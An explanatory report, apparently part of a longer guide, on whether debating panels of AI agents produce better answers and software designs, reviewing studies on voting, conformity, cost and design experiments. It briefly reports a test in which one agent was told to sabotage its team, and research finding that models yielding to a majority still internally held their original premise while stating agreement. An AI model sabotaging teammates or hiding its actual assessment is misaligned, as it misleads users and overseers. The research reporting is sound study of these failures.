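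| Test | Small model: voting | Small model: consensus | Large model: voting | Large model: consensus | Large model: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 51.7 | 54.0 | 73.8 | 72.7 | 72.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 31.1 | 36.0 | 54.6 | 57.2 | 58.0 |
| GPQA (knowledge) | 29.7 | 31.0 | 44.6 | 45.2 | 42.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading a text) | 56.7 | 43.6 | 69.9 | 56.4 | 65.7 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step questions) | 58.6 | 58.4 | 80.5 | 79.5 | 82.9 |
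| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 54.8 | 28.4 | 59.6 | 60.9 | 64.2 |

With the small model, consensus scored an average of 2.8 points higher than voting on knowledge tasks and 13.2 points lower on reasoning tasks. Kaesberg and colleagues therefore recommend consensus for knowledge tasks and voting for reasoning tasks.

The large model's results give this advice much less support. Two-thirds of voting's lead on reasoning came from the murder mysteries, where the small model had trouble following the instructions under consensus. With the large model, that gap disappeared, and consensus led on knowledge by only 0.7 points. The only big difference left was in reading comprehension, where voting did better when the text contained the answer and consensus did better at recognising when it didn't. A single agent told to reason step by step also beat the average for both methods on four of the six tests.

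Nguyen and colleagues found a different pattern with newer models when three agents with expert roles decided whether Japanese statutes supported a legal claim. Consensus beat voting with both models that had 30 billion or more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), by 88.5% to 84.8% and by 88.6% to 85.2%. Voting won with two models that had 8 billion parameters, by 89.4% to 87.2% and by 68.5% to 64.5%. The researchers suggest that stronger models correct one another's errors, while weaker ones adopt the first plausible argument. The three test sets contained only 264 questions in total, so differences of two to four points are not firm evidence.

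If this pattern holds, consensus might work better for current coding tools, which run on much stronger models. But all these questions had one correct answer, and a software design rarely does. Voting also leaves the losing proposals intact for the user to read, a practical advantage that accuracy scores don't measure. Consensus leaves one document, which may no longer show the earlier disagreements.

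### What a debate costs

A debate takes at least one model call per agent per round, counting the first proposals as a round. Three agents debating for five rounds make 15 calls. A judge that scores every round adds five, for a total of 20. The debate over the share-ranking service, with first proposals and two rounds of argument, takes nine calls.

This is a minimum for coding agents, because an agent that opens files or runs programs calls the model several times in one turn. Adding agents also increases the amount of text faster than the number of calls. When each agent reads every other agent's proposal, three agents read six proposals per round in total, and six agents read 30.

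Many debates are short. In Kaesberg and colleagues' experiments, consensus took an average of 1.42 rounds, and on MMLU all three agents agreed in the first round 59.5% of the time. Voting took an average of 3.38 rounds, mainly because it couldn't start before the third.

Longer debates don't seem to be better. Accuracy fell slightly as Kaesberg and colleagues raised the number of rounds before a vote from one to ten, apart from a jump at the end. Nguyen and colleagues also saw a decline, and both groups found that adding agents helped a little. Many of the studies in Tillmann's review report that accuracy peaks or levels off after two to four rounds, and some describe agents drifting from the original task. A limit of two or three rounds is therefore a sensible default.

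Debate did not improve on a simple majority vote in Morandi's test with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When each model answered once and the majority won, the panel needed three calls and scored 94.4% on MMLU and 99.0% on a set of school mathematics problems. Five rounds of debate took 15 calls and at least four times as long, and scored 93.8% and 99.0%. These tests left little room for improvement, so debate might still be worth the extra calls and time on harder work.

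## Whether agreement shows that a design is right

Suppose the debate over the share-ranking service ends without objections, and the user receives a design document that all three agents accept. Most people would trust it more than a plan from one agent. That trust rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Each agent judged the design for itself.
2. If the design had a serious fault, at least one agent would see it.
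3. An agent that saw the fault would say so and hold its ground.
4. The others would follow the better argument.

If all four hold, a serious fault would have prevented agreement, so a design that the agents agree on is probably sound.

The strength of this argument depends on how often the agents would also agree on a faulty design. Suppose half of all designs are sound, and the agents agree on 95% of those. If they also agree on 20% of the faulty ones, an agreed design is sound 83% of the time, because 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20) = 0.83. If they agree on 80% of the faulty ones, the figure is 54%, only slightly above the 50% chance that a design was sound before the debate.

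Those rates are invented. The real evidence comes mostly from exam questions and puzzles with known answers. It is also indirect, because most debates in the studies that Motger and colleagues reviewed end in a vote rather than unanimous agreement.

### Whether each agent judges for itself

Agents work independently only while they write their first proposals, and the variety of those proposals can affect how much discussion helps. In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026) tested groups of three small models on versions of the Wason selection task, a puzzle in which the player chooses which cards to turn over to test a rule. People tend to choose cards that could confirm the rule and overlook one that could refute it. Groups that mixed different models improved more through discussion because their first answers varied more. Among groups with equally varied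 first answers, mixing models made no further difference.

After the first proposals, an agent that agrees with another may only be repeating what the other said. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, had pairs of models look for mistakes in another model's work. When the pairs had to reach agreement, their most common failing was to repeat each other's arguments almost word for word instead of checking them.

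Assigned roles add a further problem because they divide the agents' attention. The data scientist may accept the engineer's server plan because nothing in it concerns data. So when three agents accept a paragraph, their agreement may rest on one agent's judgment, or on none if the paragraph's author was guessing.

### Whether anyone sees the fault

Chen's pairs also provide good evidence that a second model can help, because one model is often right where the other is wrong, even though they make some of the same errors. If someone could always pick whichever model was right, the pair would make 18% to 77% fewer errors than its better member.

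On hard questions, though, there may be no correct member to pick. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested teams of four different models. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, at least one member was right on 91.8% of questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, the figure was 47.5%, so no member had the right answer on more than half of the questions.

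Agreement between agents can be weak evidence that their answer is right. Tak and colleagues ran the card task with 5,700 groups, and in 1,785 of them all three agents gave the same answer before any discussion. That answer was wrong in 1,242 of those groups, or 70%. The models were small, and psychologists use this task because it misleads people, so the figure is close to a worst case. But designs contain similar traps, such as the ambiguous "date" column.

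Discussion can still uncover something no agent saw at the start. In groups where no agent began with the right answer, average scores rose by 10 to 18 points out of 100, and they rose most when the three agents' first answers all differed.

### Whether an agent holds its ground

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested ten line-ups of three agents, drawn from GPT-4o-mini and two smaller models. They compared a majority vote on the agents' first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. On common-sense questions, debate lowered accuracy in all ten line-ups, by 0.8 to 8 points. Debate also lowered accuracy in seven line-ups on MMLU, but raised it in six on school mathematics.

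Agents that changed their answers went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent shared it. An engineer who is the only one to notice a fault is in the same position. Wynn and colleagues also promised the agents a reward for every correct answer, but this didn't reduce the harmful changes. The models tested are old and weak by late-2026 standards.

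*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) measured the pressure to agree more precisely in a larger experiment. In it, 23 models answered questions alone, then answered again after reading scripted responses from four peers who all preferred the same wrong answer. Models switched from a correct answer to the peers' answer on 22.8% of MMLU questions, 54.8% of graduate-level science questions and 71.0% of questions about obscure facts.

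Some of the abandoned answers were lucky guesses. When the researchers counted only answers that the models had already kept after facing one wrong peer, the first two figures fell to 14.7% and 34.4%. Larger models were no less likely to give way than smaller ones, but models gave way more often in subjects where they were less accurate. Hussain and Nielbo conclude that models yield most where they can't check the answer for themselves.

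In the study, the most effective prompt telling agents to stand firm helped them keep 7.9 percentage points more of their correct MMLU answers, but made them 15.3 points less likely to accept a correction from peers who were right. An agent in the engineer role with this prompt would defend a mistaken cost estimate as stubbornly as a sound one.

Adding a dissenter with the right answer lowered the rate of switching on MMLU from 22.8% to 15.3%, while adding a devil's advocate that gave a different wrong answer barely helped. However, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested 12 models in *LLMs Trust Their Own* and found that a correct dissenter from the majority's own group made almost no difference.

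They also found that group labels alone affect agreement. Without labels, models adopted a wrong majority's answer 13.3% of the time. The rate rose to 16.4% when the model and the majority shared the meaningless label "Group Blue", and fell to 4.2% when the majority was labelled "Group Green" instead. Job titles may also have an effect. When Tak and colleagues assigned teacher and student roles, discussion became more rigid, but the teachers didn't simply dominate, and some who had started with the right answer gave it up.

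An agent that yields may have changed only its stated answer. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of four models that had given in to a unanimous majority, and reports that they still represented the premise behind their original answer, although nobody had stated it. In the share-ranking service, the engineer could accept nightly updates while its model still represented the $500 limit, and the user would see only the acceptance.

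Some objections never reach the discussion. In the card task, one agent often chose a card that the others had left out. People in the same position almost always proposed such a card, but the AI groups often settled on an answer before any agent had submitted it. Correct minority views succeeded mainly when an agent restated them early.

Some of the evidence is encouraging. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) had agents solve logic puzzles in which each character is a knight who always tells the truth, a knave who always lies, or a spy who may do either. An agent that was alone in having the right answer was more likely to keep it than an agent that was alone in having a wrong answer was to correct it. It was harder to get a wrong majority to change its answer.

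### Whether the group follows the better argument

In those puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Flash switched from a wrong majority's answer to the right one 34.4% of the time, GPT-5 mini 30.0%, and a smaller Gemini model only 3.6%. Tak and colleagues found a similar weakness in groups of three agents. When exactly one agent began with the right answer, the group's final average was below that agent's first score in 46% to 51% of runs. Human groups did no better on the card task, where this happened in 53% to 79% of them, though there were fewer than 100 groups.

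Pappu and colleagues asked whether a team can at least match its most knowledgeable member. Their four agents gave separate opinions, spoke in random order for four rounds, and then voted. None had an assigned role. In some runs, the researchers identified the agent with the most expertise on the question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 100 questions per test.

| Test | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Best single model | At least one member right |
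|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 86 | 86 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 76 | 83 | 78 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 51 | 60 | 52 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28 | 36 | 29 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 63 | 75 | 73.5 | 79 |

The study's best-known result is that teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their best member. These figures come from teams that didn't know who the expert was, although the abstract presents them as the loss even when the team knows. The calculation also treats the "best member" as whichever agent was right on each question, a standard that no single model meets. Teams that were told who the expert was fell 3.7% to 24.2% short. They beat the best single model on four tests and came within half a point of it on the fifth.

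Overall, an unguided team in these tests did slightly worse than its best model, but much worse in mathematics, where one model was far ahead of the others. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, so some were already old.

The ranking tasks are stronger evidence that teams waste expertise. In one, a team ranks 15 items by their value for survival after a spacecraft crash on the Moon, and its error is the total difference between its ranks and NASA's. Only one agent, the expert, received NASA's reasoning. The expert had an average error of 14.8 alone, but its team had an error of 25.4, even though the researchers had told the other agents which one was the expert and instructed them to start from its ranking. Across three such tasks, the team's error was 59% to 82% higher than the expert's. When all four agents had the expert information, the team did about as well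 as one expert, so discussion alone wasn't the cause.

The transcripts suggest that compromise hurt the teams' results. In one, the expert argued against moving a portable heater up the list because spacesuits already control temperature. Another agent acknowledged the point but still proposed eighth place as a compromise. On two of the three tasks, teams did worse the more their members proposed such compromises, and better the more they deferred to the expert. The tendency was the same on the third task, but too weak to be conclusive.

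The gap also widened as teams grew from two to four to eight agents. Pappu and colleagues suggest that members of larger teams face more pressure to compromise, though the trend could also arise because more agents are harder to coordinate. These tasks used only Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, two small models from 2024, and newer models may be better at judging when to defer.

The same thing could happen to a number in a design. Suppose the broker's bills show that each trade costs 0.2% of its value, but only the quant has read them. The data scientist and the engineer have assumed 0.1%. If the three compromise on 0.15%, the simulated profits will be too high.

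Assigned roles might prevent this by showing the agents whose judgment to trust on each subject. In the closest test, the expert information was split among four agents, who were told which of them knew what. Telling them cut the team's excess error from 66% to 17% on a task about choosing a student president, but only from 113% to 110% on the Moon task and from 50% to 42% on a similar survival task set at sea. A job title is an even weaker guide, since it doesn't show that the agent has any special information.

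One advantage of compromise is that it can limit the damage a bad agent does. Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, and the team's result barely suffered. This protection is useful because an agent that has misread the data supplier's manual could do similar damage by accident. But the researchers ran each condition only three times, and they used a ranking task, where answers can be averaged. A team that must choose between two databases can't average them to reduce the effect of a bad recommendation.

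### Why debate may add nothing to a vote

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect little from debate. In its model, an agent's belief works like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random. After each round, it adds one ball of the matching colour for every answer it has read.

Suppose the urn holds *A* balls, and a share *p* of them have the colour of the right answer. The agent reads *n* answers, of which *c* are right. The new share is

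*p*′ = (*pA* + *c*) / (*A* + *n*)

If the agents it reads are also right with average probability *p*, then *c* will be *np* on average. The expected new share is (*pA* + *np*) / (*A* + *n*), which equals *p*, so the debate doesn't change the expected belief in the right answer.

If 6 of the 10 balls are right, for example, reading three wrong answers lowers the belief to 46%, and reading three right ones raises it to 69%. Averaged over all the possibilities, the belief stays at 60%. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale.

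Voting, by contrast, helps in this model. If three agents are each right 60% of the time on a question with two options, and err independently, their majority is right 64.8% of the time, rising to 68.3% with five agents. If debate made the agents' answers identical without making any agent more accurate, the majority would be right only 60% of the time.

Choi and colleagues tested five agents on seven sets of questions. With one small model, a single agent averaged 72%, two rounds of debate 74%, and a vote without debate 77%. With another, the figures were 62%, 69% and 72%. For the first model, voting beat debate only because of simple arithmetic, where it scored 99% and debate 76%. Both methods averaged about 73% on the other six sets. On text summaries, the test most like writing a design document, quality scores barely changed over three rounds.

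The proof depends on assumptions that may not hold in a design debate. It assumes a fixed set of possible answers, but designers can invent a new one, such as updating prices nightly and company accounts weekly. It also assumes that agents count answers without weighing the reasons for them. Real models do respond to reasons, but those reasons can mislead them. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, wrong peers were slightly more persuasive when they gave a one-line justification.

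A third assumption is that an agent is, on average, as likely to be right as the agents it reads. This is false when only the quant has the broker's bills. That matters less, because Choi and colleagues extend the proof to agents that differ and find that a measure of the whole group's belief still doesn't improve on average.

In another version of the experiment, any agent that gave the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. Average accuracy after five rounds rose from 71% to 83%. Applying that rule requires already knowing the answers, but the result shows how much a reliable way to identify right answers could improve debate.

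### When debate beats a vote

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, treat the martingale as a special case and give a formula for the general one. It divides questions into three groups by the agents' first answers: a share *V* where the majority is right, a share *H* where only a minority is right, and a share *N* where nobody is. The gain from debate over an immediate vote is

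*HR* + *NI* − *VL*

Here *R* is the fraction of questions that debate gets right among those that only a minority of agents answered correctly beforehand, *I* is the same fraction among those that no agent answered correctly, and *L* is the fraction that debate gets wrong among those that a majority answered correctly.

Suppose the majority is right on 70% of questions (*V*), only a minority is right on 12% (*H*) and nobody is right on 18% (*N*). If debate corrects the group's answer on half of the *H* questions and 5% of the *N* questions, but makes 5% of the majority's correct answers wrong, accuracy rises by 3.4 points. If it corrects only a quarter of the *H* questions and makes 10% of the majority's correct answers wrong, with the *N* rate unchanged, accuracy falls by 3.1 points. Because the majority usually starts out right, abandoning even a small share of its correct answers can cancel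 the benefit of listening to a correct minority.

In their model, evidence works like extra votes. If there is no prior preference between the answers, a lone agent outvoted two to one can prevail only if the evidence for its answer outweighs the evidence for the other by more than one vote. Zhao and colleagues found that debate brought no improvement with one small Qwen model but a lasting improvement with a newer one, so models may be getting better at weighing evidence.

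Other researchers have tried different ways to make debate favour correct answers. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that debate helps on average if agents weigh one another's answers by stated confidence, provided that this confidence tracks correctness. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains agents to criticise what they read before they answer. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) cites Choi's result alongside a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat voting when one response fits the truth strongly. Confidence is the least promising of these for an untrained panel, since showing it to the agents made no significant difference in the logic puzzles.

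Those puzzles also provide the strongest case for debate. On the smallest puzzles, with four characters, the share of fully correct solutions rose from 17% before the debate to 69% after it, and on puzzles with eight characters from 3% to 36%. A wrong solution leads to a contradiction that any agent can check, so a lone agent can show the others their mistake. The gain may not all come from argument, because the debate also made the agents work through the puzzle one character at a time and allowed a stronger model to break ties.

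Hussain and Nielbo found the same dependence on checking. Reasoning step by step before answering made models 7.2 points better at keeping correct answers and 9.6 points better at accepting correct answers from peers, but only in subjects such as mathematics and physics, where a model can work out the answer. It brought neither improvement in subjects that depend on memory.

### What agents can demonstrate in a design

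An agent can check some of the claims in a software design by calculation or testing before anyone builds the service, but others depend on the future or on what the firm wants.

| Claim about the share-ranking service | How an agent could demonstrate it | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Full nightly updates cost $2,000 a month | Multiply the supplier's prices by the expected use | Whether the estimate of use is right |
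| Updates finish before the market opens | Time a trial run on all 500 shares | What happens when data arrive late |
| Every part gives "date" the same meaning | Follow one sample row from the ranking to the simulated trade | Errors that the sample doesn't trigger |
| The price history includes bankrupt companies | Search it for companies known to have failed | Whether other companies are missing |
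| The ranking will earn a profit | Test it on years not used to build it | Whether the future resembles those years |
| Daily trading is worth the added cost and risk | No test can settle this | How the firm values profit against risk |

The "date" row shows how a demonstration changes the debate. If the engineer only says that the column is ambiguous, the other two agents can outvote it or agree to "clarify the dates later". If the engineer follows one row and shows that the service buys on Tuesday morning with Tuesday evening's prices, the others can repeat the check and get the same result, so the number of agents on each side no longer matters.

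A single agent with the same files and tools could run most of these checks, but a panel can raise doubts that prompt them. For example, the quant's concern about commissions might lead someone to look up the broker's rate. The user can ask the agents to attach a calculation or test result to each claim that allows one, and to list the remaining claims separately. Three agents on the same model can agree completely on a remaining claim, such as whether daily trading is worth the risk, without any information about the firm's preferences.

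## Do agent panels produce better software designs?

Software designs can't be checked against an answer key, so testing whether panels design better means giving panels and single agents the same systems to design and grading the results. Kanamarlapudi and K (2026) ran the closest experiment to this in *LLM Consortium for Software Design Refinement*.

### Twelve ways to produce a design

They compared 12 arrangements of agents on eight tasks, which ranged from a service that shortens web addresses to billing software and an editor that several people can use at once. Each arrangement attempted each task five times, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did most of the designing. Three AI models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then scored every design from 1 to 5 on 12 criteria, including interfaces, error handling and simplicity. The overall score counts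 each Claude model's scores twice and GPT-OSS's once.

| Arrangement | How it worked | Score | Cost per design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer demanding rewrites | A reviewer rejected weak sections, and the designer had to start them again | 4.637 | $0.43 |
| Cross-model review | Gemini designed and GPT-OSS reviewed | 4.606 | $0.27 |
| Specialist panel | Three reviewers covered security, scalability and reliability | 4.552 | $0.18 |
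| Single attempt | One agent wrote one design, with no review | 4.514 | $0.08 |
| Self-revision | One agent revised its own design over three rounds | 4.503 | $0.33 |
| Same-model review | Gemini designed and Gemini reviewed | 4.493 | $0.42 |
| Structured debate | Agents argued for positions, and a judge combined them | 4.353 | $0.15 |
| Lowest-scoring merge | One agent merged three separate designs | 3.655 | $0.33 |

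The specialist panel most resembles a team of a quant, a data scientist and an engineer. It scored only 0.04 points above the single attempt and cost more than twice as much. Structured debate scored 0.16 points below the single attempt.

Self-revision and same-model review cost four to five times as much as the single attempt and scored slightly lower. Replacing the Gemini reviewer with GPT-OSS raised the score by 0.11 points and cut the cost by a third. Kanamarlapudi and K had expected specialist reviewers to beat a general reviewer by 10% to 15%, but the specialists beat same-model review by only about 1%. A general reviewer from another model family did better than all three specialists. This fits the earlier evidence that a second model family adds more independent judgment than another role.

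The rewrite reviewer's success depended heavily on its instructions. An earlier version, which could only accept or reject a design, scored 4.431, below the single attempt. When it rejected a design, the designer added a few paragraphs without changing the structure. In the later version, the reviewer had six grounds for rejection, and the designer's prompt included the instruction "Do NOT patch your previous design." The later version also cost twice as much, so the wording may not explain the whole improvement.

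In 75% of its runs, the rewrite reviewer still hadn't accepted the design after five rounds, but those designs scored well. A user who had told the two agents to continue until they agreed would usually still have been waiting for a design at that point, even though a good one already existed.

### Why merging failed

Kanamarlapudi and K expected merging to do best on complex tasks, because it could combine the best ideas from three independent designs. All three versions of merging scored below the single attempt.

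The merging agent read about 25,000 tokens of designs and wrote only 4,200 to 5,200. In one run on an order-processing system, it merged three designs of about 33,000 characters each into one document of 20,420 characters. The document from another merge on the same task had a general section on security and scalability but none on error handling.

The merging agent also tended to keep what the designs had in common. For an access-control system, the self-revising agent had defined roles, policies and rules, including a check for circular definitions. One merged design had none of these, only a diagram of servers and message queues. Kanamarlapudi and K suggest that the merging agent had settled on the level of detail at which all three designs agreed.

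In the share-ranking service, all three designs might include a database, a nightly job and a daily report, while only the quant's design limits how many shares the service can trade in a day. A merge that keeps only the common parts would drop that limit, which may be the most valuable line in any of the designs.

Kanamarlapudi and K overstate their results when they call merging "fundamentally broken". When a rubric guided the merging agent, the score rose to 4.326, close to that of structured debate. A judge also combined several positions at the end of the debates, which may have lost detail in the same way, though Kanamarlapudi and K don't examine this. Pillai's session carried the same risk, because the lead agent merged three reports. A safer method is to keep one complete design and have the other agents propose changes to it.

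### How far to trust the scores

No human graded the designs, and nobody built any of them. The scores are three models' ratings of documents, and they may not match how well the systems would work.

GPT-OSS was the reviewer in the cross-model arrangement and also one of the graders, so it may have given higher grades to designs that followed its own advice. This probably doesn't explain the result, because Opus and Sonnet graded cross-model review above same-model review by slightly wider margins (0.12 and 0.11 points) than GPT-OSS did (0.10). Without GPT-OSS's grades, cross-model review would still come second overall.

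Some of the paper's claims don't match its figures. Kanamarlapudi and K write that all three graders ranked the rewrite reviewer first, but only Opus did. Sonnet ranked it second and GPT-OSS fourth, and both put cross-model review first. The paper also recommends debate as the best quality for the money, but the single attempt scored higher at about half the cost, and the specialist panel scored 0.2 points higher than debate for three cents more. Only GPT-OSS rated debate above the single attempt.

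The number of runs is also unclear. Twelve arrangements, eight tasks and five repetitions make 480 runs, but the paper reports 520. Thirteen arrangements would make 520, and the labels skip from v6 to v8, so the researchers may have dropped an arrangement without adjusting the total. The rewrite reviewer's largest reported gains are in scalability and security, but neither is among the 12 criteria the paper lists.

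A more basic problem is that the better arrangements scored similarly. With the three merges included, the choice of arrangement explains 64% of the variation in scores. Without them, it explains only 14.5%, and the rest comes from the task, chance differences between runs and other factors. The graders also agreed least about the best designs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.81 on merged designs but as low as 0.42 on designs from the top arrangements. None of the paper's significance tests compares an arrangement with the single attempt.

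All three graders favored cross-model review over same-model review, and the difference is statistically significant, so this is among the better-supported results. The evidence that a specialist panel beats one agent is much weaker. Sonnet gave the two almost the same score, 4.753 for the panel and 4.754 for the single agent's attempt.

### When the agents hold a design meeting

*Collaborative LLM Agents for C4 Software Architecture Design Automation* (Szczepanik and Chudziak, 2025) describes an earlier experiment that came closer to a conversation between colleagues. Agents with roles such as product owner, software architect, lead developer and security specialist discussed a system in turns for one or three rounds, and other agents then turned the transcript into a report and diagrams. For comparison, a single agent replaced the discussion, and the later steps stayed the same. The experiment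 used five short system descriptions, including those of a library and a clinic, and four models that are now old.

The single agent did better than the panel on most measures. Averaged over the four models, its designs scored 4.5 out of 5 for clarity and 3.6 for feasibility from an AI judge, while the panel's scored 3.3 and 3.1 after three rounds of discussion. The single agent's top-level diagrams included about 50% of the people and systems the judge looked for based on the description, compared with 37% for the panel's. With GPT-4o, the discussion used about 500,000 tokens and the single agent about 40,000.

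With three of the four models, the panels' designs had more parts, and their diagrams opened without an error more often. Szczepanik and Chudziak take the extra parts as a sign that different viewpoints bring in more elements. But unnecessary parts add cost, and these scores don't show whether the extra parts are useful.

The panel named parts less consistently than the single agent did. On average, 30% of its names followed one consistent style, against 61% of the single agent's, and its agents sometimes used different names for the same part. Szczepanik and Chudziak conclude that a shared conversation isn't enough to keep names consistent, and suggest a common glossary. In the share-ranking service, a glossary entry for "date" could prevent the mistake that made the simulated profits wrong.

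As in the larger experiment, no human checked the grades. The researchers also say that better prompts might have improved the single agent's results, which would have widened the gap.

### Debate on software tasks with known answers

Some software tasks have correct answers or tests, so researchers can measure debate on them without relying on an AI grader's judgment. This research is recent. Oriol, Motger and colleagues searched the literature in March 2025 and found 25 studies of debate, none of them in software engineering (*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies to Enhance Requirements Engineering with Large Language Models*, 2025).

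They tested debate on sorting requirements, the statements of what a client wants from a system. Functional requirements state what the system must do, such as rank 500 shares. Non-functional ones state how well it must do it, such as finishing before the market opens. GPT-4o sorted 621 requirements in three ways:

| Method | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.6% | €0.43 |
| Two advocates and a judge, with no exchange | 81.6% | €6.98 |
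| The same, after the advocates answered each other once | 82.5% | €14.41 |

One advocate always argued that the requirement was functional, and the other argued that it was non-functional. Nearly all the improvement came before either had read the other's argument. Exchanging arguments doubled the cost and added less than one point.

The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of having several agents. The single agent wrote about 14 tokens per requirement, little more than a label, while the advocates and judge together wrote about 730. One agent told to argue both sides before answering might have closed much of the gap, but Oriol and colleagues didn't test this.

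Debate did worse when the answer had to work as a program. In *Is Multi-Agent Debate (MAD) the Silver Bullet?*, Chun, Chen and colleagues (2025) had three debaters and a judge translate code from one programming language to another. They compared the results on 250 samples with those of an existing method that used the same model without debate. The debated translations compiled more often (93% against 88%), but only 45% passed all their tests, against 67% for the existing method. A design document can similarly be tidy but describe a service that trades on prices it couldn't have known.

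The transcripts help explain the failures. In 62% of the failed translation debates, most agents disagreed at the start and agreed at the end. Chun and colleagues call this forceful agreement, a pattern in which weak answers lead the group to abandon an acceptable one.

One remedy was to end the debate as soon as the judge accepted an answer. This reduced the share that passed the tests to 11%, which suggests that the judge couldn't tell working code from code that only looked plausible. The other remedy let the judge reject all the answers, explain why and order another attempt. This raised the share to 67%, level with the method that used no debate.

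Debates about summarising code usually failed in the opposite way. In 76% of the failures, the agents began in agreement and then came to disagree. Chun and colleagues suggest this is because the same code can have many acceptable summaries. A design problem can have many acceptable solutions too, so a design debate could also move away from a good early proposal.

The best result for debate comes from software repair. In *SWE-Debate* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), agents argued about where a reported fault lay and how to fix it, and another agent then wrote the repair. The system fixed 41.4% of 500 real faults, 13 more than the best existing systems on the same model (38.8%). Its success rate fell by 4.2 points without the debate, and by 10 points without the earlier step that traced several possible paths to the fault. Having several possibilities to argue about helped more than the debate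 itself, which is another reason to have agents write separate proposals before they debate a design.

### Newer tests of teams against single agents

More recent studies look at teams of agents that divide work or review code, with or without a debate. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation* (2026), a literature review, concludes that multi-agent systems write code better than single models. Two studies from November 2026 are less favourable to teams. One of them, *When Single Agent Is Enough* (Li, Dam and Ahmed, 2026), found that single agents did about as well as teams, and sometimes better, at writing review comments and improving code.

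*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) shows that whether a team beats a single agent can depend on cost. Agents built whole code repositories, either alone or with helpers. A team whose helpers ran on the same model as the main agent scored 2.9 points higher than the single agent but cost 3.8 times as much. The margin of error ran from 3.3 points behind to 8.4 points ahead, so the lead could be chance. At equal spending, the single agent led on one test at every budget from about $1 to $5, and on another it led this team at every budget up to about $23.

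When a comparison does not control for cost, the team gets more attempts, more text and more computation than the single agent. A user may not mind paying four times as much for a design that costs cents, but the money could instead buy a stronger model or a review by a different one.

### What human architects have judged

*Bridging Requirements and Architecture* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes MAAD, a design panel of four agents that analyse the requirements, draw the models, write the design document and evaluate the result. Six software architects reviewed its designs for ten systems, including a telescope control system and a game that teaches fractions. They considered the designs well structured and comparable to early drafts in industry, but wanted a person to remain in charge. They also noted that the agents can't use much of what architects know, because it is unwritten.

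These are useful opinions but weak evidence for panels. The architects didn't compare the designs with a single agent's, and one of the researchers who built the system interviewed them. The researchers compared the system numerically with MetaGPT, which wasn't made specifically for architecture.

The same study suggests that the choice of model can matter a great deal. With GPT-5.2, the panel gave the fractions game separate parts for the story, the physics and the security of the administrator's account. With Llama 3.3, the same four roles produced four generic classes and left out the fraction arithmetic. Automatic measures of structure can give incomplete designs good scores. The Llama designs had the fewest dependencies per part, normally a sign of good design, because they contained so little.

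Other studies leave the same gap. Waseem, Abbasi and colleagues (2026), in *TimeArch*, built a panel that needs a human architect's approval between stages, but members of their own project team assessed its designs. *From Textual Requirements to Microservice Architectures* (2026) used expert judges, but they assessed designs that a model produced from a prompt, and the study had no panel for comparison. None of these studies had people grade designs from a panel and a single agent without knowing which was which, and none built software from both sets of designs and measured how well it ran.

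*Benchmarking Requirement-to-Architecture Generation with Hybrid Evaluation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to want such a test. It compared AI-generated designs with human-validated ones for 68 projects. The AI designs were usually readable, and they named the parts of a system much more reliably than the connections between them. The most common structural error was a connection that didn't belong. In the share-ranking service, a clear and professional diagram might show prices going directly from the supplier to the trade proposals, bypassing the data scientist's checks. A grader impressed by the clarity could easily give it a high score.

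A user can run a small version of the missing test. Before starting the panel, the user asks one agent for a complete design and saves it. When the panel finishes, a colleague checks both designs without knowing which is which. The colleague traces one share through each, from the supplier's price to the proposed trade, and notes every step that is missing or wrong. If the panel's design has at least as many faults as the single agent's, the panel wasn't worth its extra cost on this project.

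## How one agent's unchecked choice becomes another's starting point

A colleague who traces one share through a design will notice missing or wrong steps, but a step can work as written and still depend on a decision nobody examined. For example, the share-ranking service might trade every day only because one agent wrote "daily" in its first proposal and the others built on it.

An unchecked choice is a decision or assumption that later work relies on but nobody has tested or approved. Unlike a plain error, such as a sum the engineer got wrong, it may well be right. In a disagreement, at least two agents have stated different positions, so the user can see that there is something to decide. In a misunderstanding, such as the one over the "date" column, agents read the same words differently. With an unchecked choice, all three agents can read "daily" the same way and accept it. Daily trading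 may even be the best policy, but the user has no more reason to believe so than when the first agent guessed it.

### From a guess to a requirement

The process starts with a gap in the request. The user asked for a new ranking every day but didn't specify how often to trade. The design has to include a trading frequency, so an agent that doesn't ask the user must choose one. CAMEL's task specifier filled a gap in the same way when it decided that the trading bot would follow social media.

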